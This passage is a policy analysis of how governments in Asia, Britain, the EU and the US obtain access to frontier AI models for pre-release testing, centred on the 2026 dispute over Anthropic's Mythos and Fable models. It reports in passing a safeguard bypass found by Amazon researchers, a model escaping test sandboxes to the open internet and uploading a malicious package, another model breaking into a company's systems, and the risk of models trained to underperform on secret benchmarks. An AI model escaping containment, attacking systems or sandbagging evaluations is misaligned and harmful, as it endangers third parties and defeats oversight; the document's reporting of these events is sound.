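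If the ministry suspects a violation or receives a complaint, it may also demand materials and send officials into the company's offices to examine books, documents and "other materials or objects". A government lawyer could argue that this phrase covers a model on a server, much as an American lawyer could argue that a model is "property" under the Defense Production Act. But the Korean Act does not mention operating or testing a model, and a power that depends on a suspected violation is a poor basis for routine tests before release. South Korea has an AI safety institute, but developers have no duty to give it access.

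The penalties are small. If the ministry finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and said it would investigate during that period only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights.

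Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, imposes no fines. It directs businesses to cooperate with government policy on AI. The government may study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offer the companies guidance and advice, but it cannot demand documents or models. Japan's AI safety institute, founded in 2024, tests what developers choose to share.

### Compulsion where courts can intervene

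China has run compulsory tests before release for more than three years without bringing its AI industry to a halt, contrary to the common objection that a state cannot do this. But the test places little burden on developers, and it comes late, when a company has finished its model and wants to sell it. China has not tried requiring developers to give evaluators several weeks with a helpful-only version or to let them work on the weights, which would be a far greater burden.

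The Chinese record also cannot settle whether compulsion makes developers less candid. AISI's staff can compare what a company volunteers with what it withholds, but Chinese companies that want to offer chatbots to the public have no voluntary option to use as a comparison. They also have little practical chance to resist. Chinese law lets companies sue government agencies, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and if a regulator keeps requesting more fine-tuning without formally refusing approval, the company has no refusal to appeal.

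An American or European court would not accept that arrangement, because the power grew out of official practice and has no published criteria, deadline or reviewable decision. In the United States, the First Amendment would also rule out most of the political questions. A test account and a minimum set of tests could be kept without those questions. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, wants Congress to limit any such testing to a narrow class of frontier systems and defined risks, and warns that a safety review can otherwise turn into a licensing regime. China's filing system, which started as a form that companies sent in after launch, is a fair example.

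South Korea should eventually become the more useful precedent, because its courts are independent and companies there sue the government. Its grace period runs until at least January 2027, so nobody yet knows how a developer would respond to an investigation or whether a judge would count a model among the "objects" that officials may examine.

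## Who was given access to Anthropic's Mythos models, April to September 2026

The biggest dispute over access so far concerned Anthropic's Mythos models, which Britain, the United States and the European Union all wanted to test in 2026. When the dispute began, none of the three had a clear legal power to make Anthropic give them access. The Asian laws discussed above were not at issue.

### The limited release in April

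On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let a group of technology and security firms use the model to strengthen their defences (Nolan, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) reports that about 40 more organisations responsible for critical software got access, and that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic chose the participants, so a government that wanted the model had to ask for it.

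Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI's main result came from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial control systems.

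The simulated network was an easy target. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself. But the model's results were still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so an attacker with more computing power might get further.

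In May AISI published results for a newer version, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first simulation could easily be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. AISI had tested two versions in about five weeks without any legal power to demand access to either.

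Access varied among American agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CAISI was said to be testing the model and that the NSA was using it, even though the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had been briefed but had no access. The Treasury and the national cyber director were still negotiating on behalf of civilian agencies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone to the White House on 17 April for talks that both sides described warmly.

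White House officials also objected, on grounds of security and computing capacity, when Anthropic planned to give about 70 more companies access to the model, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quoted a statement in which Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint".

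The objection was informal, but Anthropic did not expand the programme until 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with partners that included the US government. The US government probably influenced the choice of foreign members well before it issued a legal order.

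### The Commission's wait

In April, the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, learned from Anthropic how the model worked but could not test it, according to The Decoder. Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026) reported that the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said on 4 May that Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the model's hacking abilities. That month, Anthropic declined an invitation to a hearing at the European Parliament, citing short notice.

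The Commission could not use its power to demand access until 2 August. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told the Parliament that the Commission would then also be able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, Agence Europe reported. Until then it could only ask for access, and it is unclear how directly it did so. When a journalist asked at a briefing in May whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question, according to The Decoder.

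OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model with advanced hacking skills. The offer came in a May letter from George Osborne, the former British chancellor who leads the company's work with governments. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, saw OpenAI as positioning itself as an alternative to Anthropic. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the offer covered the AI Office, businesses and national governments, and included security briefings from OpenAI's engineers. The Commission had the same legal position towards both companies, so the law cannot explain why OpenAI offered access and Anthropic held back.

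By the middle of May, news reports and AISI's own publications gave this picture:

| Body | Access to Mythos Preview | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Had tested two versions | 13 May |
| CAISI (United States) | Reportedly testing | 21 April |
| NSA (United States) | Using the model | 21 April |
| CISA (United States) | Briefing, no access | 21 April |
| BSI (Germany) | Talks, no access | April |
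| European Commission | Four or five meetings, no access | 12 May |

At the end of May, Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco. Over the following weekend, the company told the Commission that ENISA, the agency that helps Europe defend its networks, could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU body to get the model. Anthropic had not invited the AI Office, which would soon be able to fine the company.

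The offer required the EU to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards before ENISA could have access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. That was a reasonable condition, since anyone who broke into ENISA's test account would have had a very capable hacking tool. The two sides were still discussing terms when the US government intervened.

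### The export control directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a Commerce Department licence. Bloomberg, which had seen the letter, reported in an account carried by News Times (2026) that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

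The order did not apply to American citizens, but they lost access too. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An online service can estimate a customer's location from their internet address, but not their nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

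As worded, the order also covered AISI's British testers. It stopped Anthropic from giving ENISA the new Mythos model without a licence, less than two weeks after the company offered the agency a place in the programme.

Lutnick's letter did not explain the government's specific concern. According to later reports, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told officials about it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's account that Lutnick acted because Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

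Anthropic disputed the severity of the weakness. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed abilities that other public models already had. It argued that withdrawing a model for this reason would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

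Anthropic later said that several older, weaker models had reproduced the results in Amazon's report, and that CAISI had tested the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. The company had a strong interest in getting its product back, but both claims are specific enough for an independent tester to check. The administration did not publish comparable evidence with its order.

The dispute suggests that testing before release does not settle such questions. US officials and AISI had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and Anthropic says the testing, including work by private testers and its own staff, took thousands of hours in total. Nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic had warned that narrower ones were likely. There was no agreed standard for how serious a bypass had to be before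 the government should withdraw a model.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A difficult trick that produces results available from a free model would score low, while a simple prompt that unlocks many kinds of attack would score high, particularly if people were already sharing it online. The scale would help evaluators compare findings, but someone would still have to decide which score justifies stopping a release.

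### Whether the order was lawful

American export rules normally apply to published categories of goods, software and technology, but the Commerce Department can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Export rules came to apply inside Anthropic's own office because showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as sending it abroad, which is called a "deemed export".

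The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers and members of Congress raised several doubts:

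- **Whether a model is a controlled item.** An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, covered model weights. The June letter seemed to cover the model itself, although the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter did not name that something.
- **Whether using a model remotely is an export.** Anthropic's customers send prompts to its servers and never receive the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
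- **Whether the order could apply worldwide.** The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Chinese intelligence officer.
- **Whether the department followed the required procedure.** Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked if it had skipped the consultation between agencies and the public notice that the 2018 Act requires. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem voluntarily.

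The objection about remote use looks strongest, because companies had relied for years on the department's opinions, which were still on its website. The government's best argument is the danger posed by the models' reported hacking abilities, which Mayer Brown accepts gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That worry could support a licence requirement for China or Russia much more easily than one for the whole world.

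An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but the government lifted it before a court had settled these questions. A future commerce secretary could therefore try the same approach, and a developer would again have to choose between obeying at once and risking prosecution.

### How the models came back

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed in place for the moment.

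OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, also to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown describes this as a response to a government request. A request may have been enough because Anthropic's models were still under an order.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that the company said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute gave him the power to approve AI models, and Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before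 the directive, had set up only voluntary testing, but export law served as an approval power for the eighteen days the controls were in force.

The controls may also have served as an access power. On the day they ended, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised to lend them technical staff during the tests and let them examine new safeguards. The company says these promises partly continue work it was already doing, and its earlier cooperation with CAISI supports this. But the promises were probably not purely voluntary, because Anthropic made them after two weeks in which the same government controlled whether it could sell its best product.

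The Commerce Department had few other options. Just Security observes that without broader safety rules, the department may have to keep issuing private orders to single companies. A law with graduated powers would have let officials demand Amazon's evidence, order a short test and require a repair while the public kept using the model.

### ENISA gets in

ENISA still did not have access to the model after the directive ended. On 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and promised to step up the talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Only a set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over its foreign partners. Export controls no longer blocked ENISA, but the US government still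 had influence over which organisations got access.

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, and he credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released a week earlier. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that OpenAI had previously given the agency GPT-5.6-Cyber.

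ENISA had waited 101 days since the report of Anthropic's offer, and the directive had been in force for only 18 of them. Negotiations over what the agency could do with the model took up much of the remaining time. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the final terms allow only defensive use. Security was probably a real difficulty too. The day before Regnier's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that badly configured tests had let four of its models reach the open internet, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Since this had happened to the developer, an agency new to such models had good reason to be careful. The Commission is building a secure testing platform, but does not expect to finish it until the end of 2026.

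Neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration ENISA was testing, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* pointed out. They also had not said whether ENISA could examine anything beyond the model's answers, how long it would have, or what would happen if it found a serious danger. Like AISI, ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine.

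The AI Act gives the power to demand access to the Commission, not to ENISA, and Regnier's statement mentioned cooperation but no legal demand. The Next Web therefore reads too much into the episode when it presents it as one of the first examples of the Act working as intended.

### Goodwill, nationality and another country's law

In spring, Anthropic chose which evaluators to trust with the model, taking the US government's opinion into account. None of them got access through a legal demand. From 12 June, foreign nationals needed a licence regardless of whether Anthropic trusted them, so an experienced British tester needed one just as an anonymous user in Moscow did.

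A European power to demand access would not have solved that problem. If the Commission had been able to order Anthropic to provide access to Mythos 5 in mid-June, the company would have faced European fines for refusing and American criminal penalties for complying, unless Lutnick granted a licence. The American restrictions applied equally to voluntary access. Any government that relies on access to another country's models, whether by law or by agreement, needs that country's government at least not to object.

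The case is much weaker evidence on whether a legal power gets evaluators better access than goodwill does. AISI had no such power and got access months before the EU, but it had also been testing Anthropic's models since 2024. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer quotes, called AISI's record proven and the AI Office "an unknown quantity". The AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, but it had never run a test like AISI's. Anthropic may also have preferred an evaluator that could not fine it. No public evidence distinguishes between these explanations.

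The timing of ENISA's access also leaves it unclear whether the AI Act made a difference. Anthropic made its offer two months before the Commission's power came into force and provided the model 39 days afterwards. The approaching deadline may have hurried the company, since Sioli and Regnier had both mentioned it in public. It is just as possible that the two sides needed the summer to agree on security, and that ENISA would have got Mythos 5 in September without the Act.

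## Testing by agreement in the United States, 2025 to 2026

Apart from the eighteen days of export controls, the US government has gained access to frontier models by asking for it. No federal statute lets officials demand a model for testing, and the president probably has no such power under older laws. CAISI has agreements with five developers, and a White House scheme now invites companies to submit models with strong hacking abilities. Developers can refuse both, but the government is also their customer and controls their exports, so refusing could still hurt them even though no law forbids it.

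### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST and became the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that people expected CAISI to shift from AI safety to AI acceleration, but it kept testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

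Its official tasks are narrower than the old name suggested. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* lists unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This second task could weaken trust in the evaluations, because a European official could reasonably wonder whether a reassuring CAISI report on an American model was meant to protect it from regulation.

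The page's title comes from a second renaming. CAISI had become CAISSI by October 2026 because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the 2024 memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements provide for joint research and for testing models before and after release. By then CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, often using models with reduced or removed safeguards.

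CAISI has two other advantages over most evaluators. NIST says that staff from across the government may join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. In a classified environment, testers could ask a model directly about a dangerous virus, which the British testers could not do in 2023.

The agreements give CAISI access to models but much less control over them. NIST's announcement mentions no duty to submit every new model, no minimum testing time and no right to delay a release. If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and other agencies, but the only changes the announcement mentions are "voluntary product improvements". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and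 Anthropic did not provide for publishing the results and did not cover every frontier developer. The new agreements cover more developers, but Meta was not among the five companies. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test.

It is also unclear how much the companies were responding to pressure. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models. The negotiations must have started before those reports, but a developer that expected compulsory testing had a good reason to sign a milder agreement first.

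CAISI is small and unstable. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government reportedly pushed out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. A developer deciding how much to tell CAISI cannot know who will run it when the next model is ready. In Scholz's model of repeated enforcement, this kind of doubt undermines cooperation.

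### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". The change reportedly followed calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft had asked for access up to 90 days before release. The version he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order*).

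Section 3 of the order, in Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets up the scheme in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. They also set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still working on counts as covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
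3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its secrets and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to the trusted partners, not when it plans to release it publicly. If partners are due to get a model on day 30 and the public on day 60, officials who get access on day 0 have it a month before anyone else outside the company and two months before the public. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum and sets no minimum, so a developer that gave officials access on day 29 would also comply. One day is enough to run some automated tests, but not a full evaluation.

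The second step also has a gap, because the NSA learns of an unreleased model only if the developer asks for a decision or mentions the model some other way. A company that thinks its model is near the threshold can avoid finding out by not asking. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme would miss risks if major developers declined to join, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the testing period was too short.

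The benchmark covers only hacking, so testing for biological and chemical weapons risks still depends on CAISI's agreements. The order does not name CAISI. It gives NIST's director a consulting role but does not specify which agency's staff would test a model that a developer handed over. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that CAISI has a role in the scheme.

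The order gives nobody the power to block a release. It states that nothing in Section 3 authorises a compulsory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. But another section preserves all the powers that agencies have under other laws, so Lutnick's export directive ten days later was consistent with the order's wording, although it took two models off the market.

The administration defends this design by arguing that heavy regulation would slow an industry that the United States leads. The Congressional Research Service accepts that the review could help agencies find dangerous abilities earlier, and that companies might gain closer cooperation with the government's security experts. The voluntary framework was also complete two months after the signing, whereas a bill in Congress could easily have taken years.

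### An unpublished framework

On Monday 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by its deadline, but did not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day officials met industry representatives to go through the framework. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the text and that only participants would learn the details. CBS News reported in September that the framework was still not public.

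There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and a list of tests might also show attackers what the NSA considers feasible. But these reasons do not apply to the review procedure. Officials could publish how long reviews last, who may become a trusted partner and what happens after a bad result without revealing any test questions. Nolan reports critics' warning that the private rulebook may decide "who gets a head start in the AI race". This complaint comes mainly from smaller developers outside the process.

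The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes two more specific criticisms. First, the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. Second, the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a hospital or utility that gets turned down cannot tell why. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

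These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. They do not rely on fees from AI developers, which avoids the problem that ruined the pollution audits in Gujarat. But they depend on the Defense Department, so they are not independent of the government, and the department was in court with one of the developers when the federation made its proposal.

CAISI's reports had given outsiders some view of the testing, but in June administration officials told CAISI to pause them while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports this, citing The Wall Street Journal, which described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The pause may not have covered foreign models, since NIST's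 website lists an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June.

In October the White House decided to move three of CAISI's senior officials closer to its own staff. An official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters. By November CAISI was informally reporting to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think being close to the president could bring CAISI more influence and more money, which it plainly needs. Both could happen, since a better-funded CAISI might find more and publish less. Outsiders would then have no way to check whether anybody had acted on its findings.

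### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that refuses the US government on one subject may suffer for it on another. The clearest case so far is the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although that decision did not concern testing.

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei three days to accept such terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days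 later the department ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

Hegseth used two laws that let the government exclude a supplier it considers a security risk. Anthropic challenged his use of each law in a different court and got opposite results.

| | Defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts it can affect | The Defense Department's | Potentially all federal contracts |
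| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | Suspended the designation, 26 March | Refused to suspend it, April |
| Later ruling | Designation illegal, August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the California judge found in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The September ruling by the judges in Washington concerned a different statute, so the two rulings do not strictly contradict each other. The Washington ruling mattered more in practice, because it let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

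The government argues that no army should rely on a supplier that might disable its product during an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department believed its contract allowed. In April the court had weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military supplies during a war (MeriTalk). The Pentagon, like any customer, can also refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes.

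The last point would justify cancelling the contract. A supply-chain designation goes further by also stopping other companies from using Claude in their work for the department. Only one earlier use of these powers was publicly known. Lawfare accepted that Claude raised some real questions about reliability, but argued that Hegseth had exceeded his legal authority and that the evidence did not support the required findings. The majority on the Washington court has since rejected Lawfare's view of the evidence under the procurement security act, though Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

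The designation did not stop cooperation on testing. While it was in force, CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos Preview and the NSA was using it. This suggests that the government was not uniformly hostile to Anthropic. It is also fair evidence that Anthropic had its own reasons for working with evaluators, since it was suing other parts of the government at the time.

Still, the September ruling could help a government that wanted more access. The risk that the court accepted comes from the developer's control over how its model behaves, which every company that hosts its own model has. If a developer refused to let evaluators look for hidden behaviour, the Pentagon could cite the refusal as a reason to distrust the product. It would have to support that claim with evidence, and the California ruling suggests that it could not punish the company for objecting in public. The threat would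 matter more to a developer with large federal contracts, and such contracts are likely to grow. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

### The NSA and research on encryption

In December 2026 a dispute arose between the government and AI companies over research on the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress in this area. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal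 it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of the companies agreed to pause.

The companies did not announce a pause in their reply. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers and were not an immediate threat. Both companies had restricted access to the findings, were keeping their methods secret and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to replace the affected cryptography and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

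In the government's own statement that day, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's new coordinator for AI, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The denial is hard to reconcile with VandeHei's account, unless the request came from elsewhere in the administration or officials don't consider a pause in one line of research to be slowing AI.

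The episode partly supports the voluntary approach, because the companies told the government about a serious discovery in unreleased models, apparently without any legal duty to do so. The NSA used the warning to urge organisations to replace vulnerable encryption. Under an access power, evaluators would have had to think of testing for this and reproduce months of specialised research. The request to pause also seemed reasonable, since findings of this kind could expose banking and private messages if stolen, and the NSA probably understands the danger better than any other agency.

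VandeHei claimed broader government involvement, which would be harder to defend as voluntary. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He called this smart and proactive, but also compared it to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or the legal power used. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could be two of the models.

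If he is right about the others, the administration has been exercising an approval power that its own executive order disclaims. A developer that withdraws a model after a private request has no order to challenge in court, much like a Chinese company whose regulator keeps asking for another round of fine-tuning. American law allows the developer to refuse, but it would know that the same government had used export controls and a supply-chain designation against Anthropic within a single year.

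## Bills that would require access in the United States, 2025 to 2026

Congress could replace these informal arrangements with a statute. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the first major bill in September 2025. OpenAI published its own proposal in June 2026. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill on 21 July, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced another two days later. All four proposals would require developers to give an outside tester access to their most capable models, but they differ on who the tester should be and whether a bad result should stop a release. None had become law by early December 2026.

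### Senator Warner's bill

S.5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, is a U.S. Senate bill that would give the NSA access to every frontier model at least 21 calendar days before the provider "introduces [it] into interstate or foreign commerce". Access includes the weights, the configuration files and the software needed to run the model, which goes well beyond the known voluntary agreements. The NSA would probably get its own copy, since it would hardly need the software otherwise, but the bill does not state this outright. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) advises developers to prepare for a secure transfer.

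With a copy of the weights, the NSA could question the model about secret subjects on classified machines, read its activations and retrain it to stop refusing. But the bill does not require the developer to supply a helpful-only version, its own test results or any help from its engineers. The NSA would have 15 working days, while the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 as adequate. The bill covers software "necessary to operate" the model, which may not include the separate filters that block dangerous answers. Without those filters, the agency could measure what the model can do, but not how well the finished product prevents misuse.

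The bill defines a frontier model by its abilities. It covers any model, or combination of models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, economic security, or public health or safety. This would include a small model that is very good at hacking, which would fall below a threshold based on computing power. However, a developer can count computing operations before training starts but has to test a model to find out what it can do. The words "could be modified" also make the definition very broad, because they include whatever a model could do after fine-tuning.

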